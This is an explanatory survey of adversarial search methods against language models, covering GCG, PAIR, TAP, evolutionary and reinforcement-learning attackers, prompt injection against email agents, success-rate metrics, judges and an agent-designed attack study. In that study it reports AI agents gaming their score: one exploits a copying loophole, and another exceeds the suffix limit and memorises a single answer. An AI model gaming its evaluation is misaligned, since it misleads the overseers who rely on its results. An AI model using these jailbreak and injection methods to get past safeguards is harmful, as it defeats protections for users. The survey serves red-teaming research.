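# Whether adversarial search methods transfer across modalities and threat models

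## What an adversarial search is and what it means for one to transfer

An adversarial search is an automated search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. A program sends the system a candidate input, scores the response, and uses the score to choose what to try next. Developers run such searches to find weaknesses before release, and attackers can run the same ones afterwards. The practice came from research on image classifiers, where simple algorithms could reliably find small changes to a picture that made the classifier mislabel it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers then applied the approach to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and found that it was slower, needed more computation and was less reliable there. Researchers built most of the current methods to get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse,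 and have since applied them to image generators, voice models, software agents and systems that write code.

The target is the model or whole system under attack, including its filters and tools. The search method is the procedure for proposing, scoring and choosing attacks. The harness is the reusable software around the search method. It connects to the target, scores attempts, limits the number of tries and checks for success. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can do, and what counts as success.

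### From a chatbot to an email agent

Suppose a team has a method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs a user gives a model to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. The team now wants to test an assistant that reads a person's email and calendar and can send messages. Here the user is the victim, and the attacker is someone who emails them. The attack is a prompt injection, an instruction that a third party plants in material a model reads while working for someone else.

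Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, made this move with two well-known jailbreak methods. GCG swaps individual tokens (the word fragments a model reads) using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output. TAP has a second language model write and rewrite attacks in ordinary prose, and needs only the target's responses. The tests used 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal in AgentDojo, which simulates office software, banking, travel booking and workplace chat.

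GCG and TAP needed substantial changes to work against agents. Against a chatbot, GCG pushes the model towards opening its reply with agreement. For agents, the researchers aimed for a plain sentence in which the agent says it will carry out the attacker's goal. They chose this over the more obvious target, the exact tool call that sends an email or deletes a file, because such structured commands are long and one wrong character breaks them. The plain sentence also worked better in a side-by-side test. They put the searched tokens on both sides of the attacker's goal and used only printable characters so that the text would survive the data formats it passes through. For TAP, they gave the attacking model a catalogue of injection strategies and, after each attempt, showed it which tools the agent had used. They also dropped TAP's step for discarding off-topic candidates because it did not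 help.

The success check changed too. For a chatbot, a judge (a model or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded) can read the reply and look for forbidden content. AgentDojo instead inspects the simulated world after the agent has finished, checking, for example, whether an email was sent or money was transferred. TAP still used a language model as judge to steer the search, scoring how far the agent's first response showed an intent to obey. The judge caught every real success, but it also passed many attacks that had failed in execution. Only 52% of the attacks it passed had worked on the small open model Qwen3-4B, and only 29% on OpenAI's GPT-5. Using this judge as the final check would have produced a reported success rate nearly twice the true rate on Qwen and more than three times the true rate on GPT-5.

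With these changes, TAP succeeded in about 45% of trials on Qwen3-4B and GCG in about 24%. Jailbreak papers often report success rates over 80% for such methods. Against GPT-5, TAP's success rate stayed below 5%.

### Three claims in one word

The statement that jailbreak methods "transfer" to the email agent could be any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

- Input transfer: an attack input found on one target also works, unchanged, on another.
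- Method transfer: a search method built for one setting still finds attacks when someone runs it afresh in another.
- Harness reuse: the software runs in the new setting after a change of connectors only, meaning the code that feeds inputs to the target and reads its outputs.

Method transfer can succeed where input transfer fails. Hofer and colleagues tried GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B unchanged on GPT-5, and they succeeded less than 2% of the time. TAP, run afresh against GPT-5, succeeded at least once in four runs on 30% of the task pairs. This comparison is not clean because it mixes two methods and two measures, but TAP's own attacks show the same split. Injections that claimed authority and gave blunt commands worked easily on Qwen and largely failed on GPT-5, while the fresh search found others that presented the instruction as a routine part of a document.

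The opposite can also happen. GCG needs gradients, so nobody outside Google can run it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights are not public. But strings that GCG fitted to many tasks at once on Qwen worked on Gemini 7.7% of the time. Qwen served here as a surrogate model, which is a model the attacker can access and uses to prepare attacks on another target.

Harness reuse, where the same attack software is run in a new setting, is another distinct case. The researchers could not run TAP on another small model, Gemma3-4B, because no available serving software let that model make tool calls in the required format, so the missing result is not evidence that Gemma resists the attack. In another test, they left the GCG software as it was but replaced its gradient guidance with random token choices. On two of the four AgentDojo domains, the success rate rose from about 25% to about 33%. So the software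 worked in the new setting, but the gradients, which are the central idea of GCG, contributed nothing measurable there.

The most common mistake in safety claims is treating a failure of input transfer as a failure of the method. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that rearrange or mark up an agent's prompt so that the user's task stands out. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack, adjusted to the particular target or defence it faces, succeeded more than 95% of the time on the same benchmark.

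Human attackers produce the same pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which contestants broke all 13 models. The organisers then published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. Because these 95 were selected, they show that such attacks exist but not how common they are. The competition also turned up attack templates that worked across several model families.

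### The threat model as five choices

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they control, what they see, how many tries they get, and what counts as success. In one scenario from the competition, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker is an outsider who has sent a fake marketing message and controls only part of its text. They know the exact action they want, and can see the whole conversation up to that point and which tools the agent has used, but not the full definitions of those tools. They can try as often as they like during the contest. They succeed if the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and says nothing in its reply that would alert the user.

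Dziemian and colleagues say this is more generous to the attacker than real life, where an attacker would first have to find out details such as email identifiers and tool names. It is stricter in one respect, because the attacker cannot follow up after seeing how the agent responds.

The table gives typical choices for four settings. Organisers of tests often grant more.

| Setting | Attacker | Controls | Sees | Tries | Success |
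|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat jailbreak | The user | The messages | The replies | Many, until the provider steps in | The reply contains the forbidden content |
| Text-to-image filter evasion | The user | The text prompt | An image or a block notice | Many, until the provider steps in | A forbidden image gets past the filters and shows what the attacker wanted |
| Prompt injection | A third party | One email, page or file | Often nothing | Few per victim, but many victims | The agent carries out the attacker's action |
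| Code misuse | The user | The request, sometimes project files | The code and what it does when run | Many, until the provider steps in | The agent writes or runs harmful code that works |

An attacker who sends a prompt injection by email may get one try with each reader, but the same email can go to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out in its system card (the safety report released with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. Even a low success rate per reader can therefore add up to many compromised agents.

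An attacker with white-box access to a model has its weights and gradients, while one with black-box access has only its outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box attackers into those who also see the probabilities the model assigned to each possible token and those who see only the finished text. Attackers also differ in what they know about the situation, and Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact task the user will set from one who knows only the general kind. For the less informed attacker, they used TAP to search for a single injection that would work across many tasks in three of AgentDojo's four domains. Against GPT-5, these injections kept working on new task combinations in the same three domains, but their success rate fell to 0% in the fourth, travel.

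Jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish where an attack enters from what it is meant to achieve, and count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy. A planted instruction to write malware would be both. Marking an email as read breaks no safety policy, so the competition scenario is only a prompt injection. This matters for method transfer because a jailbreak search looks for ways past a refusal, and an email agent has no reason to refuse to mark a message as read. The attacker instead has to change whose instructions the agent follows.

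The success condition needs the same care in code misuse, because fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more successful attacks. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), a paper on automated attacks against code agents, reports an experiment in which adding injection-style text to a set of risky coding tasks cut the refusal rate from 18.5% to 13.5%. The attack success rate did not rise; it was 54.4% before and 53.3% after.

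### What a success rate counts

Attack success rate (ASR) can mean two things. Attempt-level ASR is the share of attempts that succeed, and scenario-level ASR is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A third measure, success within N tries, is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in N tries. Scenario-level ASR is the same idea with N fixed by the test's budget, so it means little unless the budget is stated.

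If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1%, the chance that 200 tries all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. With 15 tries, it is about 14%. A developer could truthfully publish 1%, 14% or 87% for the same target, depending on the number of tries counted.

Real results rarely follow the formula. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts per scenario. When the model operated a desktop with extended reasoning on, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that same independent chance, Shade should have succeeded at least once in about 9 of the 14 scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from a single scenario,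 where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. The coding tests show a milder version of this pattern. There, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, which would predict at least one success in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade succeeded in only 13.

When scenarios differ in difficulty and tries within each are independent, putting the average success rate into the formula always overstates the share of scenarios broken, because extra successes in an already broken scenario add nothing to the count. The 87% therefore assumes that the weakness is spread evenly across scenarios. If the weakness is concentrated, the share is lower, but the risk is no lower for anyone whose use of the agent resembles the broken scenario.

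The two kinds of ASR can move in opposite directions. In the coding tests, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a safeguard that inspects tool results, attempt-level ASR fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Changes this small may be chance, but a reader who saw only one of the two measures would get the wrong impression of the other.

Success rates also depend on what counts as a try. In the four-run figure for TAP on GPT-5, each try is an entire search containing many candidate attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attempt is one interaction with the agent, and contestants chose which attempts to submit for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the roughly 272,000 attempts and 12.8% of the roughly 68,000 submissions.

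The mix of attempts matters just as much. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers an earlier, larger competition in which over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or some 3.4%. That average includes every attempt, even crude first guesses. When the organisers ran a selected set of the attacks against the models, the success rate across the tested behaviours came close to 100% within ten queries for most models. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition.

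## How the main search methods work and what each needs from its target

GCG and TAP both run the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate inputs.
2. Score each one by running it on the target.
3. Select the candidates worth keeping.
4. Update whatever produces the next proposals, and start again.

The methods differ most in the last step, the update. GCG carries forward one improved string, TAP keeps a handful of promising prompts with their histories, and reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. Best-of-N sampling has no update step and sends random variations of a prompt until one works.

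Both worked examples below use the same harmless goal. A tester wants a shop's chatbot to write a poem about a teapot, although its instructions forbid poetry. The figures are invented.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. GCG keeps the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short run of tokens that the search can change. The search tries to find a suffix that makes the reply open with a chosen phrase, such as "Sure, here is a poem about a teapot", on the assumption that a model that begins by agreeing will go on to comply. The phrase repeats the request because, if the target were only "Sure", a suffix that changed the subject could score just as well.

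Write t₁ to t_T for the tokens of the phrase, and x for everything the model reads before it replies, including the suffix. The search tries to make this loss small:

L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(t_T | x, t₁, …, t_{T−1})

Each p is the probability the target gives to the next token of the phrase. A loss of 0 would mean the reply is certain to open with the phrase. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms, calls this the token-forcing loss. It also counts more than 30 methods derived from GCG.

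A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so testing every swap at every position would take far too long. GCG uses the gradient to choose which swaps to test. Inside the model, each token starts as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, all zeros except for a 1 at the token in use. The gradient of the loss with respect to that vector has one value for each vocabulary token, which GCG uses to estimate how the loss would change if that token were swapped in. The estimate is rough because gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. GCG therefore takes the most promising tokens at each position, draws a random sample of those swaps, runs each one through the model to get its true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

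Suppose the suffix is three exclamation marks and the loss is 4.0, so the reply has about a 1.8% chance of opening with the phrase. One step might look like this:

| Swap | Change the gradient predicts | Loss when actually run |
|---|---|---|
| First token becomes "kettle" | −1.5 | 3.8 |
| Second token becomes "verse" | −0.9 | 3.1 |
| Third token becomes "begin" | −1.1 | 4.3 |
| Third token becomes "tin" | −0.6 | 3.9 |

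GCG keeps "verse", although it ranked third by gradient. The suffix is now "! verse !", and the chance has risen to about 4.5%. The next step computes new gradients from this suffix.

In the original GCG experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and each token had a shortlist of 256 candidate replacements, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. Each step tested 512 of them, so 500 steps took 256,000 runs of the model. Considering all positions at once greatly improved results. With the same number of runs per step, GCG got Llama-2-7B-Chat to output an exact harmful string in 57% of cases, while AutoPrompt, an older method that picks one position before looking for swaps, did so in 3%.

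GCG needs a model's weights, but no attacker model, and no judge while it runs. The 256,000 runs happen on the attacker's own hardware, where no provider can count or block them. To attack a closed model, the attacker can search for suffixes on open models and try them on the target. In 2023 this worked on GPT-4 for 47% of requests and on Claude 2 for 2%, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. Success on closed models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, which suggests the suffix was overfitting to the open models. Nasr and colleagues used GCG on only one of the twelve defences they attacked, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

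### Language models that write the attacks

PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, needs only the target's replies. An attacker model writes a prompt for a given goal, the target answers, and a judge marks the answer as a success or a failure. After a failure, the attacker receives the prompt, answer and verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The attacker receives the whole history, while the target receives each prompt as a new conversation. Chao and colleagues found that running many short, separate conversations worked well. They ran 30 of at most three rounds each, or at most 90 queries per goal.

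*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned these separate lines into a tree. In each round of its method, TAP, the attacker writes several variations of every prompt still in play. An evaluator model discards those that no longer match the original goal. The rest go to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. The search ends if a reply scores 10; otherwise, only the highest-scoring prompts advance. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) classes this as beam search, a standard way to explore a tree while keeping a fixed number of branches.

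For the teapot poem, with four variations and room for two survivors, a first round might go like this:

| The prompt asks for | On topic? | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teapot poem for a school lesson | Yes | Refusal | 1 |
| A teapot product description that rhymes | Yes | Two rhyming lines, then plain prose | 6 |
| Advice on mending a teapot's handle | No | Never sent | – |
| The words of a teapot's song in a play | Yes | A prose summary of such a song | 3 |

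The search keeps the product description and the song. In the next round, the attacker reads both exchanges and their scores, then writes four variations of each.

The published settings allow four variations of each prompt, ten survivors per round and ten rounds. That caps the search at 340 queries: 4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight. It usually stops much sooner. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP found jailbreaks for 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, the rate fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search 40 times and counted any success. Without the off-topic check, the rate was 72% and the average rose to 55 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues think off-topic prompts could crowd the useful ones out of the ten places. The check may only help in chat, since it did not help Hofer and colleagues with agents.

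### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a larger and more varied set of past attempts. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a controller program divides the candidates into separate populations. It also sorts them into a grid by length and diversity and keeps only the best in each cell, so that one successful style cannot displace the others. At each iteration, the controller selects some strong candidates and some random ones. A language model called the mutator reads these with their scores and the target's responses, then writes eight new candidates.

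Scoring the attacks was the hard part. A score that records only whether an attack worked treats a near miss the same as a hopeless attempt, which reduces the search to random guessing. Log-probabilities, which GCG relies on, were not useful here either. The researchers instead gave the mutator the target's output as text, along with a score from 1 to 10 from a separate critic model.

Each search could use up to 800 queries but mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200. Results varied a lot from run to run, so several independent searches might well beat one long one. The choice of evolutionary algorithm seems to matter less, since the elaborate controller beat a plain single-population version in only a few settings.

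### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

PAIR, TAP and the evolutionary search start over for each new goal. Reinforcement learning instead trains the attacker model. The model writes a batch of attacks and receives a reward for each, and its weights are updated to make the attacks that scored better than the rest more likely. After training, it can write attacks for cases that were not in its training.

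Many current versions use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For a group of attacks on the same case, it gives attack i, with reward rᵢ, the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

In a group of eight attacks, each given a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a single success gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them.

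Papers disagree about how serious a problem scarce rewards are. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) presents GRPO as a solution, and *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that comparing attacks within a group gives a useful signal even when all rewards are low. This works only if the rewards differ, so *Learning to Inject* combines the success reward with one for preserving the user's own task and another based on a comparison with the best attack so far.

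Plain GRPO did badly with only a yes-or-no reward. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, and on average only 5% of single attempts succeeded across 13 benchmarks. The attacker kept reusing the wording of its few early successes and stopped exploring. *PISmith* therefore added a reward for variety when the attacker's output becomes too uniform, and gave successes extra weight while they are rare. The variety bonus alone raised the success rate to 57%, the extra weight alone only to 9%, and the two together to 87%. On the same benchmarks, TAP reached 11% and PAIR 16%. *PISmith* trained its attacker on just 100 examples from one of the 13 benchmarks.

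Training an attacker takes a lot of compute, and testers often repeat it for each target. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a setup for one such attacker, RL-Hammer, that uses five A100 data-centre GPUs, makes 20 passes over 310 training cases, and trains a new attacker for every target model. A quarter of the reward weight goes to attacks on a weaker second model, so that the attacker can earn some reward early in training.

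Trained attackers also tend to keep returning to a few easy topics, as Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks*. They use a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, with a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. To make the attacker explore, they periodically fine-tune the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then restart the attacker, so that the easy attacks stop working. This adds only about 6% to the computation, but the tester must be able to retrain the target, so outsiders can't use the method on a closed model.

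### Human attackers

Human red-teamers run the same loop by hand. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues organised, participants submitted one text at a time, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised. They didn't need gradients or a numerical score because they could read a failed run and work out what went wrong.

People can add a lot to an automated attack. In a small exercise by Zou and colleagues, some requests had still failed against GPT-3.5 with the GCG suffixes attached. One of the researchers reworded the plain-language part, spending at most 30 seconds on each request, and got nearly all of them through. People have also found general tricks that automated searches do not, such as spreading a request over several turns. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that these tricks transfer well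 between models. But manual search is slow, people vary in skill, and it can be expensive, as with the $20,000 in prizes the competition offered.

### Scores, attacker models and judges

The table sets out what each method requires, with query numbers from the set-ups described above.

| Method | Access to the target | Guiding score | Queries to the target | Attacker model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
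| GCG | Weights and gradients, or a surrogate's | Graded (the loss) | 256,000 per attack | None | Final check only |
| PAIR | Outputs | Yes or no, plus the reply | Up to 90 per goal | Willing and capable | At every attempt |
| TAP | Outputs | 1 to 10, plus the reply | Up to 340 per goal | Willing and capable | At every attempt, plus an off-topic check |
| Evolutionary search | Outputs | 1 to 10, plus the reply | Up to 800 per scenario | Willing and capable | At every attempt |
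| Reinforcement learning | Outputs, sometimes token probabilities | Graded, or yes and no with extra measures | Many in training, few afterwards | Willing and trainable | At every training attempt |
| People | Outputs | None needed | Limited by time and pay | None | Final check only |

Finding a model that will act as the attacker can be hard, because models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse to help with red-teaming too. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 open models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs using PAIR, TAP and two similar methods.

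Success depended heavily on how the attacker and target models compared on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The study's typical curve is logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79, where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), ASR is the share of requests broken within 25 tries, and the gap is the attacker's logit exam score minus the target's. This gives about 31% for evenly matched models and about 7% when the attacker scores 50% on the exam and the target scores 73%. A weak attacker can therefore make a target look safe. The exam is only a proxy, though, and four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their scores would predict.

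Judges can count failed attacks as successes and miss successful ones. Early GCG evaluations often used a crude check that counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a set list, such as "I'm sorry". *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists the phrases. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 examples. A phrase check counted 23% of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, did so for only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues still chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks.

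Such choices can change the reported success rate. Zou and colleagues reported that GCG broke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 56% of individual requests. Chao and colleagues ran the same code for the same 500 steps and got 2%. Llama Guard's misses alone would lower the rate from 56% to about 30%, so much of the drop must come from the different set of requests or some other change in the set-up.

The search loop may not need a strong judge. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with a range of judges and the same attacker. Better judges were better at picking out the strongest prompt, but the share of requests broken by at least one of the 25 prompts barely changed. A tester can therefore search with a weaker judge that takes less compute, then recheck every candidate with a better one. This may not carry over to TAP, where the judge also determines which branches are kept.

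### What a new setting changes

The loop stays the same when a search moves to a new setting, but the tester has to specify five parts of it again.

- Input space: what the search may change, and in what form. When the agents in *Claudini* attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, they could use a suffix of 30 tokens and none of the control tokens that mark the parts of a conversation.
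- Objective: what the search pushes the target towards. An agreeable opening is useless against a classifier, so *Claudini* aimed for output that skips the reasoning and goes straight to a harmless verdict.
- Feedback: what the search learns from a failed attempt. Where a detector screened the target's input, Nasr and colleagues passed the detector's confidence score back to the search. Without it, the mutator could not have told how close a blocked attempt had come.
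- Success check: how the tester establishes that the attack really worked. This has to be separate from the objective, because a search will exploit any gap between the two. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the goal was to make the target output a particular phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase over and over, which raised the score because language models tend to echo repeated text, and revealed nothing about the defence. A stricter check can also make the task itself harder. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 95% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent, which tests a single decision. On AgentDojo, where the agent must also choose the right tool and fill in the details correctly, it managed 24%, or 52% after training on more varied tasks.
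- Budget: how much the search may spend, and in what unit. A GCG query is one pass through a model the attacker runs. A TAP query is a full reply from the target, on top of calls to the attacker and evaluator models. *Claudini* counts arithmetic operations instead, which puts white-box methods on an equal footing but says little about an attacker whose account the provider may close after a few dozen suspicious prompts.

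## Search algorithms developed on one task and run on another

A move to a new setting usually changes several of these parts at once, so when a search does badly, it is hard to tell whether the algorithm or the objective is at fault. *Claudini* keeps the objective fixed by having every algorithm minimise the token-forcing loss that GCG uses. The researchers developed algorithms on one task, then ran the best ones on a different task and a different model.

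### How the agents developed the algorithms

The AI agents rewrote the program that searches for attacks, rather than writing attacks themselves. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In each round it read the results so far, programmed a new variant, ran it with a fixed limit on arithmetic operations, and used the score to plan the next one. The run needed a $200 subscription and five A100 GPUs.

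The agent started from 33 methods published from 2019 to 2026, along with their scores. Some methods had parts that only make sense for jailbreaking. One gave five times the weight to the first token of the forced reply, such as "Sure". Another steered the output away from about 100 words typical of refusals. The researchers removed most of these parts to compare the optimisers alone, so a method that ranks low in this study may still be an effective jailbreak.

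The task was to make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The search chose the model's entire input, which was 15 tokens long. The agent ran 19 experiments on Qwen-2.5-7B, then 44 on Llama-2-7B and 37 on Gemma-7B, with five random target strings for each model. The researchers switched models when progress stalled. The final tests used new target strings on these three models and two others the agent had never worked with.

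For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the older methods with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose an algorithm's next numerical settings. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Why the strings were random

"Sure, here is a poem" is already a plausible reply to many prompts, so an algorithm can score well on that target by exploiting what the phrase means. Ten random tokens mean nothing, and no topic or tone makes them more likely, so an algorithm can lower the loss on them only by searching well.

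The input was longer than the target string, so it could contain the string itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the Codex coding tool, found this loophole within eight attempts and began its searches from a copy of the target string. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison. The table shows the losses on Qwen-2.5-7B, where lower is better.

| Algorithm | Loss on development strings | Loss on new strings |
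|---|---|---|
| By Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| By Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| By GPT-5.5, with copying | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| By GPT-5.5, without copying | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| By GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Strongest older method after tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 |

The copying version has the best score in both columns. Copying works for any string, so testing on new strings could not reveal the shortcut. It became clear on a new task, the prompt-injection test described below, where this version did worse than the best tuned older method. The injected text in that test already contained the word the attacker wanted, so copying it in again probably added little.

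### Overfitting to strings and to models

Optuna kept finding settings that lowered the loss on the development strings after the improvements had stopped carrying over to new ones. This is probably because five strings are a small sample and results vary widely between strings. Among 2,500 trials, some settings will score well partly by luck, and choosing the lowest loss favors those settings. Optuna also cannot change how an algorithm works, so once the settings are roughly right, further tuning does little except fit the sample.

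Settings can also overfit to a model. The clearest case is ADC, an older method that lets each suffix position hold a weighted blend of tokens and gradually narrows it to one token. The next table gives average losses on new random strings. Versions 15 and 82 are by Claude.

| Model | ADC | Tuned ADC | Tuned I-GCG (a GCG variant) | Version 15 | Version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.62 | 5.24 | 2.24 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
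| Llama-2-7B | 6.63 | 10.89 | 3.16 | 4.39 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.25 | 7.02 | 3.27 | 3.11 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (held out) | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.86 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B (held out) | 2.57 | 5.74 | 2.01 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.47 | 6.03 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

Tuning on Qwen-2.5-7B improved ADC on that model but made it worse on the other four. Other methods improved overall. For example, GCG's average over the five models fell from 4.43 to 3.26 (lower is better).

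Claude's algorithms have the lowest averages, but most of their lead comes from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On Llama-2-7B, which was used in 44 of the 100 experiments, version 82 does worse than plain GCG (4.15), and tuned GCG does best (3.05). On Gemma-2-2B, untuned ADC, one of the methods the agent started from, does best.

Version 15 dates from the first 19 experiments, when the agent had worked only on Qwen-2.5-7B. Its average is almost as good as version 82's, so the agent did not need the two later development models to beat Optuna. Version 82 is better on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-7B but worse on both held-out models. The losses vary enough from string to string that this could be chance, but the same pattern would be expected if the agent had begun to overfit to its development models.

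### From random strings to prompt injection

The researchers then ran the algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger version of the injection-resistant model that Yin and colleagues attacked. Each test paired a harmless user instruction with a document marked untrusted. The attacker controlled text at the end of the document, including a 20-token suffix, and tried to make the model output the word "Hacked" instead of following the user. Neither the model nor the task had been used to develop the algorithms.

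Claude's best algorithm found a working suffix for all 50 instructions, a scenario-level ASR of 100%. Kimi's algorithm also reached 100%, GPT-5.5's version without copying reached 92%, and the best tuned older method reached 82%. On the 8B model, with a tenth of the computing budget, Kimi's algorithm reached 92% and Claude's reached 84%.

This is method transfer: the algorithm searched afresh for each instruction, using Meta-SecAlign's own gradients.

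The 100% success rate is more reliable than the 18-point lead. The first version of *Claudini*, from March 2026, reported 56% for the best older method, and the revision reported 82%. Scores for older attacks also vary widely elsewhere. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B that range from 23.7% to 88%. *Claudini* therefore recommends comparing new attacks with older ones given the same tuning.

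The test also made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The search fed tokens straight into the model, and some of those sequences would turn into different tokens if converted to text and tokenized again. Someone who plants an instruction in an email can only supply text. They also rarely have the model's weights, and without them they would need something like the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues ran against Meta-SecAlign.

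### A run against a single model

In a separate run, the Claude agent worked only on the safety classifier GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. It developed its algorithms on one harmful request and reduced the loss from 4.97 to 1.19 in 96 experiments. The researchers then tested the algorithms on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithm got 40% of them past the classifier, while GCG and three related methods each got at most 10% past it.

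After about 95 versions, the agent stopped finding real improvements and began to game the score. It lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, tried one random seed after another, and started each search from the best suffix of the previous one. The training loss fell to 0.03, but the gain did not carry over to new requests, because by then the agent was storing an answer to one request and little in the algorithm could help on another.

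The revised paper adds a second run against the same classifier, in which the agent's algorithm succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. The older methods' success rate also rose sharply between the two comparisons, so the increase from 40% to 80% is not a clean measure of the agent's progress. In the second run, the older methods had a lower loss than the agent's algorithm in training but a higher loss in testing, so a tester who chose by training loss would have chosen a worse algorithm.

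The two lines of work also ended with different algorithms. The winner on random strings was built on ADC. Against the classifier, an early ADC-based version scored 5.06, worse than several alternatives, and the agent built on other methods instead. It did little tuning of ADC there, so this is weak evidence that the best starting point depends on the target even when the loss function is the same.

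### Mostly known parts

Most of the gains came from combining published ideas. Against the classifier, the agent first tried two methods separately. MAC smooths the gradient by averaging it over recent steps, and TAO ranks replacement tokens by how well they line up with the gradient's direction. Each reached a loss of about 4.2. When the agent merged the two methods and tuned the result, the loss fell to 1.84.

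Adding a gradient-scaling trick from I-GCG to ADC was the decisive step on random strings. Kimi K2.6's own run produced the same combination with different numerical settings. The more original ideas were ways to get a stuck search moving again, such as replacing a few tokens at random and continuing from there.

The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They treat the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, partly because the agents could run no experiment smaller than a complete attack, whereas a person would investigate a failure halfway through. But the agents had 33 earlier methods to draw on, and they would have much less to recombine in a setting with few published attacks.

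### What the two tasks had in common

Forcing a model to output random strings and injecting instructions into Meta-SecAlign involve different models and threat models, but they are the same mathematical problem for the optimiser. In both, it had access to gradients and changed text tokens to force a known output string. The transfer result is strong evidence that an optimiser can generalise across problems of this kind. We can infer little from it about voice models, or about agents whose weights the attacker cannot see.

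In the Meta-SecAlign test, the forced word was also the attacker's entire goal, so a low enough loss meant success. A jailbreak search usually forces only an agreeable opening, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the GCG suffix with the lowest loss may not produce a jailbreak. In *Snare* (2026), which tests a defence called TrapSuffix, running GCG for 4,000 steps instead of 1,000 lowered the average loss from 1.19 to 0.95, but the success rate stayed at 0%. A better optimiser may not help against such a defence if the attacker keeps the same objective.

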